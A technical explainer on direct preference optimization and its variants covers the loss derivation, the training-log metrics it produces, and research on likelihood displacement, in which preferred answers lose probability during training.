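# Failure modes of offline preference optimization and how they are diagnosed

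## How offline preference optimization works and what its logs record

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a fixed collection of compared answers. Each item contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model judged to be better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without the model writing any new answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

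Offline preference optimization can go wrong in characteristic ways. Some models end up repeating a single word. Others write answers of the wrong length, refuse harmless requests, or do worse on questions that the data did not cover. The preferred answers can also become less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The training loss can look excellent during these failures, in large part because of how it is defined.

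RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces the last two stages with one loss. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most open "aligned" models in May 2023 had gone through SFT only, and that developers didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until that autumn. Lambert calls DPO and related methods direct alignment algorithms.

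DPO is still in use, though it is seldom discussed in work on frontier models. The open models Olmo 3 (November 2025) and SmolLM3 (July 2025) went through DPO on reasoning traces after SFT. Nvidia combined DPO with a classification loss for Nemotron 3 (December 2025). Liquid AI trained LFM2 (November 2025) with a version of DPO that corrects for answer length, then with a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert, who lists these cases, suspects that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

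### Preference pairs, the policy and the reference model

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the training library TRL, gives a minimal preference pair with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". Real answers run to hundreds of words. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and people label them, but developers often reuse public datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers and a strong model judged them.

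A preference label indicates which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct and noticed that models weaker than it had written about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. Training Llama to make those answers more likely could make it worse.

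Training starts with two copies of the SFT model. One, the policy, is trained, and the other, the reference model, stays frozen as the point of comparison. When the data came from a different model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen answers so that the reference at least resembles that model.

Each copy of the model assigns a probability to any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The product is tiny, so implementations use its natural logarithm, measured in nats. A log-probability of -100 means a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is normal for a hundred-token answer.

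### From reward maximization to the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the goal of RLHF's last stage. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for its reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The policy should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

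Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}$. If the denominator were a probability distribution, the expression would itself be a KL divergence, and its minimum would lie where $\pi$ equals the denominator. The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, but dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the division has no effect on which policy is best. The solution is

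$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

So the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of a hundred tokens. The trick in DPO is to solve for the reward instead:

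$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how rewards produce preferences. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can work out. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$, the part of the reward that survives is the implicit reward:

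$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Asking the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference between their implicit rewards is the margin.

The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair:

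$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\beta$ scales the step. The $\sigma$ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and approaches 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weight can make the model degenerate. The last bracket gives the direction of the step, which is up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one.

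The reference model is absent from that last bracket because its parameters never change. It therefore affects the size of the step each pair causes, but not its direction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. This is accurate, but the constraint is weaker than it may sound, because the DPO loss does not measure drift on answers the policy generates during training, as RLHF does.

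### A loss that depends on one difference

Introductions to DPO commonly say that it raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this description alongside a compact form of the margin that does not bear it out. Let $\rho_\theta$ be the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's under the policy, and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ the same ratio under the reference model. The margin is then

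$$\beta\,\big(\log\rho_\theta-\log\rho_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so multiplying both by the same number, however small, leaves it unchanged. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list three ways DPO can therefore lower the loss: the chosen answer's probability rises while the rejected one's falls, both rise but the chosen one's rises more, or both fall but the rejected one's falls more.

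Take β = 0.1 and a pair whose answers both start at a log-probability of -100. After training, the chosen answer stands at -110 and the rejected one at -150. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (-10) = -1 and 0.1 × (-50) = -5, so the margin is 4. The loss has fallen from 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) to 0.018. Yet the chosen answer has lost 10 nats, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely than before. Two other end points produce the same loss:

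| Chosen answer ends at | Rejected answer ends at | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -110 | -150 | -1 and -5 | 4 | 0.018 | 22,000 times lower |
| -90 | -130 | +1 and -3 | 4 | 0.018 | 22,000 times higher |
| -50 | -90 | +5 and +1 | 4 | 0.018 | 5 × 10²¹ times higher |

A drop of 10 nats makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely, but spread over a hundred tokens it is 0.1 nat each, which lowers the typical token's probability from about 37% to 33%. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, the lost probability must move to other answers. Whether the drop matters depends on which answers gain, and the training loss doesn't show that.

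Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make the same point with three possible answers, of which the data compare only two. For the loss they study, every policy with the right probability ratio between the compared pair is a perfect solution. If that ratio is 4 to 1, probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 fit the data perfectly, and so do 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, which put nearly all the probability on an answer that nobody judged. A language model has vastly more than three answers available. In practice, the solution reached depends on the model's starting point, how its parameters link the probabilities of different answers, and when training stops.

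A margin of 4 requires the two answers to move 40 nats apart at β = 0.1 and 8 nats apart at β = 0.5. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model in the sense that the loss settles after a smaller change.

### Variants and the terms they add

Several well-known variants still depend on a single difference but change how they measure it or which function they apply to it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses this shared structure to write preference losses as one formula, with DPO as the case where the function is $-\log\sigma$.

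Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, swaps that function for a squared error. Let $h$ be the margin before multiplication by β. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^{2}\right],$$

so the gap should reach a fixed size and stop there. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. The motive was a weakness in DPO's use of β. If judges always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best DPO policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever β may be. A dataset with one label per pair looks exactly like unanimous judges. RLHF suffers less, they argue, because its reward model usually underfits such labels. In their small experiments with three options, DPO converged on a single option at every strength of regularization,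 and IPO stayed near the reference when the regularization was strong. No language model was involved, so the tests illustrate the mathematics and leave the size of the effect in practice open.

IPO limits only the gap between the answers. It does not keep the probability of any one answer near its reference value, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. In the worked example, end points of -110 and -115 would meet the 5-nat target, with the chosen answer again 22,000 times less likely. Even a perfect IPO loss does not guarantee that the model favours the chosen answer, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), because the target is added to the reference model's existing preference. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, a policy that hits the target still favours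 it by 15.

SimPO changes how the score is measured. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score each answer by its average log-probability per token, $s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)-\gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's once both are multiplied by β. Per-token averages are small, so β is much larger than in DPO, typically 2.0 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. The loss does not include the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent drift, and they measured a low KL divergence in their runs.

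Length-normalized DPO is a halfway house. It keeps the reference model and divides each answer's implicit reward by the answer's length, so that the score inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\frac{\hat r(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r(y_l)}{|y_l|}.$$

TRL offers this kind of normalization under the name "sigmoid_norm".

Anchored preference optimization (APO) breaks with the single difference, and it comes in two versions:

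$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big)-\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big).$$

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability above its reference value and lowers the rejected answer's below its own. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further. The first two rows of the table have the same DPO loss, but their APO losses differ. The APO-zero loss is -0.26 when both answers fall and -0.68, which is better, when the chosen one rises. The APO-down loss is better when both fall, at -0.71, than when the chosen one rises, at -0.25.

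APO-down deliberately lowers the probability of chosen answers, an approach D'Oosterlinck and colleagues intended for data with weak answers, such as UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback with APO-down gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the best results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero gave the best results when the chosen answers were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of the model's own answers. A fall in the probability of chosen answers can therefore be the right outcome, rather than a fault, when the model already writes better answers than the dataset contains.

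The simplest way to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss. This is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a weight λ. Two older methods, SLiC-HF and CPO, include it, and TRL lets users add it to DPO with any weight. In the worked example, with λ = 1 and no division by length, the fall in the chosen answer's log-probability from -100 to -110 would add 10 to the loss, far more than the 0.675 reduction in the preference loss.

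### What the trainer logs

TRL's trainer logs a row of averages at regular intervals. For a batch containing only the example pair, the main columns would have the following values.

| Name in TRL | What it records | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| rewards/chosen | implicit reward of the chosen answer | 0 | -1 |
| rewards/rejected | implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0 | -5 |
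| rewards/margins | chosen reward minus rejected reward | 0 | 4 |
| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs with a positive margin | 0 (a tie) | 1 |
| logps/chosen | log-probability of the chosen answer under the policy | -100 | -110 |
| logps/rejected | log-probability of the rejected answer under the policy | -100 | -150 |

Dividing a reward by β gives the change in an answer's log-probability, in nats, since the start of training. A negative rewards/chosen therefore means that the policy assigns the chosen answers lower probability than the reference model does. Judged only by its loss, margin and accuracy, the run in the example would look flawless.

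The "logps" columns in actual logs can hold whole-answer totals, although Hugging Face defines them as the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which sounds like a per-token figure. In a model card reposted on AlphaNeural, the column for chosen answers rises by 25.0 nats, from -1,201.9 at step 10 to -1,176.9 at step 40. The chosen reward rises by 2.50 over the same steps, a tenth as much, as expected for whole-answer totals at β = 0.1. The rejected answers also became more likely in this run, but the chosen answers' rewards rose more, so the margin grew from 0.34 to 1.28. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.8%. It counts only the sign of each pair's margin, so it can fall when a few margins turn negative even if the average margin grows.

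"Accuracy" can also mislead, because it records whether the chosen answer gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model, which doesn't show which answer the policy is now more likely to write. If the chosen answer starts 50 nats behind the rejected one and makes up 35, the pair counts as correct even though the chosen answer is still 15 nats behind. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

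Other trainers log much the same quantities under different names. An example log from Thinking Machines, taken 8% of the way through a run, has a "dpo_loss" of 0.684, a "chosen_reward" of 0.054 and a "rejected_reward" of 0.032, which means the model has barely changed from its starting point.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asked what it meant that the chosen reward had risen to 15 and the rejected reward had fallen to -35. The reply explained that these rewards are scaled differences of log-probabilities. At TRL's default β of 0.1, they would correspond to log-probability changes of +150 and -350 nats. A pair with a margin of 50 has a weight of about 10⁻²² in the gradient, so it stopped contributing to training long before its margin reached 50.

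TRL also logs the entropy of the policy's predictions, the raw scores (logits) behind its token probabilities, the size of the gradient, and the share of tokens in the chosen answers that the policy rated most likely. The trainer computes all the model's scores on the dataset's text, so the logs contain nothing that the policy wrote itself. A developer who wants to know how the model now answers has to sample from it separately.

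## Preferring "No" to "Never": how preferred answers lose probability

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer loses probability, as long as the rejected answer loses more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) say likelihood displacement occurs when the preference loss has fallen but the chosen answers have a lower average log-probability than before training. Even with a single prompt and one-token answers, about the simplest setting possible, the chosen token's probability fell by as much as 0.96.

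### One prompt and two tokens

Each prompt in the experiment quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it. The statements either fit or conflict with the view that the ends justify the means. Razin and colleagues first ran SFT on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 of these prompts with one-token answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They repeated each combination of model and tokens ten times and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

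| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gainers with a similar meaning | Gainers with a different meaning | Chosen token at step 100, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | none | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | other forms of "no" | "Yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | none | +0.71 |
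| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | none | – |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" | +0.86 |

The "other forms" differ from the chosen token only in capitalization or a leading space. A dash means the chosen token was not among the three biggest gainers in most runs.

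Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, where Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", is benign because the probability went to variants of "yes" with a lowercase letter or a leading space. The clearest catastrophic case is OLMo-1B. After five steps of training it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most in every run that counted.

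Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two training steps, often from a peak reached during DPO. In four of the six cases, the chosen token ended up more likely than it had been before DPO, so those four completed runs don't meet the formal definition of displacement. OLMo-1B's swing to "Yes" was also temporary. By step 25, the token that had gained the most probability was "no" with a leading space, up by 0.90. The early steps may still better reflect ordinary training, which shows the model each pair once or a few times, not a hundred.

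The experiment shows that a preferred answer can lose probability without long answers, interference between training pairs, limited model capacity or an SFT stage, all of which other researchers had blamed. In models that had skipped SFT, the chosen token still lost probability, and Llama-3-8B's "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. With IPO in place of DPO, OLMo-1B's "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" and "Sure" again gained probability.

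### How one gradient cancels the other

The arithmetic of a single training step shows how a chosen answer can lose. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small step on each answer:

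$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The positive number $C$ combines the learning rate, β and the pair's current weight in the loss. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. Each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

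Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has length 3, the rejected answer's has length 5, and their inner product is 12. In units of $C$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 9 - 12 = -3 and the rejected answer's by 12 - 25 = -13. Both fall, but the difference between them grows by 10. If the lengths were swapped, both would rise, the chosen answer's by 13 and the rejected answer's by 3. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on TL;DR, a dataset of compared summaries of Reddit posts. Both log-probabilities rose in a Mistral 7B run and fell in a Llama-3 8B run. The researchers also found that the rejected answer's gradient was often longer, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall.

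The equations also explain several remedies. If a loss multiplies the chosen gradient by $d_w$ and the rejected one by $d_l$, the chosen answer gains whenever

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\|g_w\|^2.$$

An NLL term raises $d_w$. DPO-Shift, a 2025 variant, lowers $d_l$ by multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.5, the chosen answer in the example would gain 3 and the rejected one would lose 0.5, but the gap would grow by only 3.5 instead of 10. With a factor of 0.4, the rejected answer would gain too. Yuan and colleagues instead propose dividing each gradient by its own length. To first order, this guarantees that the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise.

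### Where the similarity comes from

Gradient entanglement describes the effects of similarity between two gradients, but not its cause. Razin and colleagues start from the same expression and prove three theorems that trace the similarity to vectors inside the model.

A language model predicts the next token by computing a vector from the text so far. This vector is called the hidden embedding, written $h_x$ for a prompt $x$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding $W_z$. The inner product $\langle W_z,h_x\rangle$ is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The theorems assume that training can adjust hidden embeddings freely, and they leave out the network that computes them.

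When both answers are one token long, the softmax denominators cancel, and the difference in log-probability is $\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},h_x\rangle$. Training therefore pushes $h_x$ along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. But this also changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens in neither answer.

In an invented example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" the most likely answer. Suppose "No" and "Never" differ only along one direction, which runs from disagreement to agreement. "Yes" is at 1 on that direction, "No" at -1 and "Never", a stronger denial, at -2. The training direction is "No" minus "Never", or -1 - (-2) = +1, which points towards agreement. The starting probabilities are 60% for "No", 30% for "Yes" and 10% for "Never". Moving the hidden embedding by 0.5 along the training direction changes the logits of "No", "Yes" and "Never" by -0.5, +0.5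 and -1. "No" falls to 41% and "Never" to 4%, while "Yes" rises to 55%. The preference loss still improves, because "No" is now about ten times as likely as "Never", up from six times.

Theorem 1 gives the general condition. The chosen token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

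The first term is large when the two answers have similar unembeddings. The sum is large when the unembeddings of tokens that are already probable point in the direction of $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Theorem 2 shows which tokens gain probability. A token's log-probability grows in proportion to $\langle W_z,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all tokens outside the pair.

Training also changes the unembeddings, and that part of the update favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-prompt setting, a chosen token can't lose probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed. They use this result to argue against the squeezing effect, a rival explanation in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer raises the probability of the answers that were already most likely.

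The measured vectors fit this account only loosely. In all six cases, the component of $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$ orthogonal to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the component along it, so a large part of the update was unrelated to the chosen token. The difference was most extreme for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the orthogonal component measured 3.14 and the parallel one 0.16, yet the chosen token's probability fell less for that pair than for any other in the table. The geometry helps explain the direction of the change in probability but doesn't by itself predict its size.

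Theorem 3 extends the analysis to answers of many tokens, where hidden embeddings matter as well. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position. If training makes a rejected token less likely at one position, the update therefore spills over to a position in the chosen answer in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. Writing $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ for the hidden embeddings at position $k$ of the chosen and rejected answers, the additional downward push grows with

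$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^w_k,h^l_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^w_k,h^w_{k'}\rangle.$$

The coefficients α lie between -2 and 2 and depend on the tokens at the two positions and the model's predictions there. More than 69% of them were positive across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

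$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of each answer's hidden embeddings. A higher score should mean a larger loss for the chosen answer. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

### Testing CHES against the wording of the answers

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a second dataset of compared answers. They ranked the pairs by score and took five groups of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group for one epoch.

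On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen answers lost. Training on the highest-scoring group caused severe displacement, while chosen answers in the lowest-scoring group became more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Two other measures did not predict displacement in the same test. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the second was the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. When the groups were based on these measures, the chosen answers gained probability in nearly all of them, and the few losses were minor.

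A small edit distance between the two answers was a serious candidate explanation. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had observed in *Smaug* that DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers when the two answers in a pair are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues work through this case token by token. In their example, the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected answer is the same except that it begins with "Negative". The training signal is clear at the first word, so "Positive" gains probability. The later words are identical in both answers, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time.

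The two pushes don't cancel, because the model gives the shared words different probabilities in the two sentences. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 90% after "Positive" and 80% after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. The contexts are so alike that both pushes act on much the same parameters, so the larger downward push lowers the shared word's probability. This argument relies on the shared words being at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. Each further shared word then adds to the loss of probability.

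Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the chosen answer more likely when it was only the word "Positive", less likely when "sentiment" followed, and even less likely with the full ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The two gradients became more similar as the shared ending grew longer, as the theory predicts. But their inner product never exceeded the threshold above which the chosen answer's probability should fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the formula, which is accurate only for very small steps, is too loose here.

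Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

In the earlier example, where the chosen answer lost 10 nats and the margin reached 4, a penalty with λ = 1 would lower the margin to -6 and raise the loss from 0.018 to about 6. The penalty disappears once the chosen answer returns to its reference probability, whereas an NLL term keeps raising that probability.

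Shared wording can therefore cause displacement, but it can't be the general explanation, because one-token answers have no shared ending and can still lose probability. On UltraFeedback, where two models usually word their answers quite differently, Razin and colleagues learned nothing useful about displacement from edit distance.

One weakness in the evidence for CHES is that the score depends on answer length. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected answer raises the score just by adding terms. If every position had the same hidden embedding with norm 1, a 100-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected answer would score 100 × 200 - 100² = 10,000. Swapping the two answers would give -20,000.

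The extremes of the real ranking look similar. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, the preferred answer is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected answer is a 16-token fragment that contains no recipe. Razin and colleagues didn't report how well the difference in length alone would have predicted displacement, so some of the score's success may come from length. They also define a version of the score that divides by the answers' lengths, which they used to filter safety data.

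Another theorem in the same paper shows that a pair's own score is not the only factor, since other pairs in the dataset can lower the probability of its chosen token even when they don't contradict it.

### Probability that leaves the pair

Preferred answers may also lose probability because the normalizing term $Z(x)$ drops out of DPO's derivation. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that without this term, nothing in the loss keeps the combined probability of the two answers near its original level.

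A language model's probabilities always sum to one, as Im and colleagues acknowledge. The loss doesn't determine how much of that total goes to the two compared answers, a gap that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated with three answers. This gap explains why displacement can happen under DPO, IPO and SimPO, but not why it happens to some pairs and not to others. The groups in the CHES test all used the same loss, yet chosen answers gained probability in some and lost it in others, so the difference must lie in the pairs.

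The accounts are therefore less opposed than they appear. The missing term makes displacement possible, and the two gradients determine whether a given step causes it. Similar embeddings and shared wording can make the gradients overlap.

Im and colleagues' remedy is to penalize any change in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{2},\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

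Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from dominating. N-DPO adds this penalty to length-normalized DPO. The penalty differs across the three end points that had identical DPO losses in the first section. For hundred-token answers, before multiplying by λ, it is 0.078 when the log-probabilities end at -110 and -150, 0.006 at -90 and -130, and 0.102 at -50 and -90. It is smallest where one answer's probability rises and the other's falls. Im and colleagues used small values of λ, between 0.025 and 0.1.

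They trained three models on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for length.

| Model | Before training | DPO | N-DPO | DPO with an NLL term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 15.9 |
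| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

N-DPO also did better than DPO on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Llama's average fell by 3.25 points after DPO and rose by 3.04 after N-DPO. For Mistral, the penalty reduced the drop from 2.80 points to 0.98, and for OLMo it turned a drop of 1.58 into a gain of 0.72. Adding the penalty to SimPO had mixed effects. For example, it more than halved the gap between OLMo's SimPO and DPO scores on AlpacaEval 2, but lowered its average on the seven benchmarks by about four points.

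The penalty's contribution is less clear, because N-DPO also normalizes for length. In a separate comparison, Im and colleagues removed the penalty by setting λ to zero and kept the length normalization. Restoring the penalty added 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. These differences are small, and they are the only informative part of the comparison because its scores don't match those in the main results.

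### Why models improve anyway

DPO improved all three models on AlpacaEval 2, although it made chosen answers less likely. To explain this, Im and colleagues examined individual tokens. In Mistral, 4.9% of 58,655 tokens lost 2 nats or more during DPO, and these tokens accounted for about 68% of the net drop in log-probability. In OLMo, only 1.8% of tokens lost that much, but they also accounted for about 68% of the drop. The remaining tokens lost an average of 0.1 nat in Mistral and 0.05 in OLMo, which lowers a typical token's probability by about 10% and 5%.

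The small loss of probability on a typical token suggests that the drop really is concentrated, although selecting the tokens with the largest drops will always make it look that way. Newlines, commas and words such as "the" and "and" were among the most common outliers. At these points, a different choice can lead to an equally good sentence.

An answer's log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce that exact text, but a user needs only a good answer, and there may be many. If a token's probability falls from 1% to 0.005%, the answer loses 5.3 nats and becomes 200 times less likely. But the model hardly ever chose that token, and less than one percentage point of probability has moved at that position. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 0.45%, the answer also loses 5.3 nats, but the model's behaviour at that position changes almost completely. Someone who sees only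 the total in the training log can't tell which of these happened.

Im and colleagues think that most outliers are of the harmless kind, because unlikely tokens have the largest gradients. The formula $1-p$ partly supports this. A token at 1% gets a much larger gradient than one at 99%, but nearly the same gradient as one at 0.0001%. Their outlier tables don't include the tokens' probabilities before training, so this part of the explanation remains an inference.

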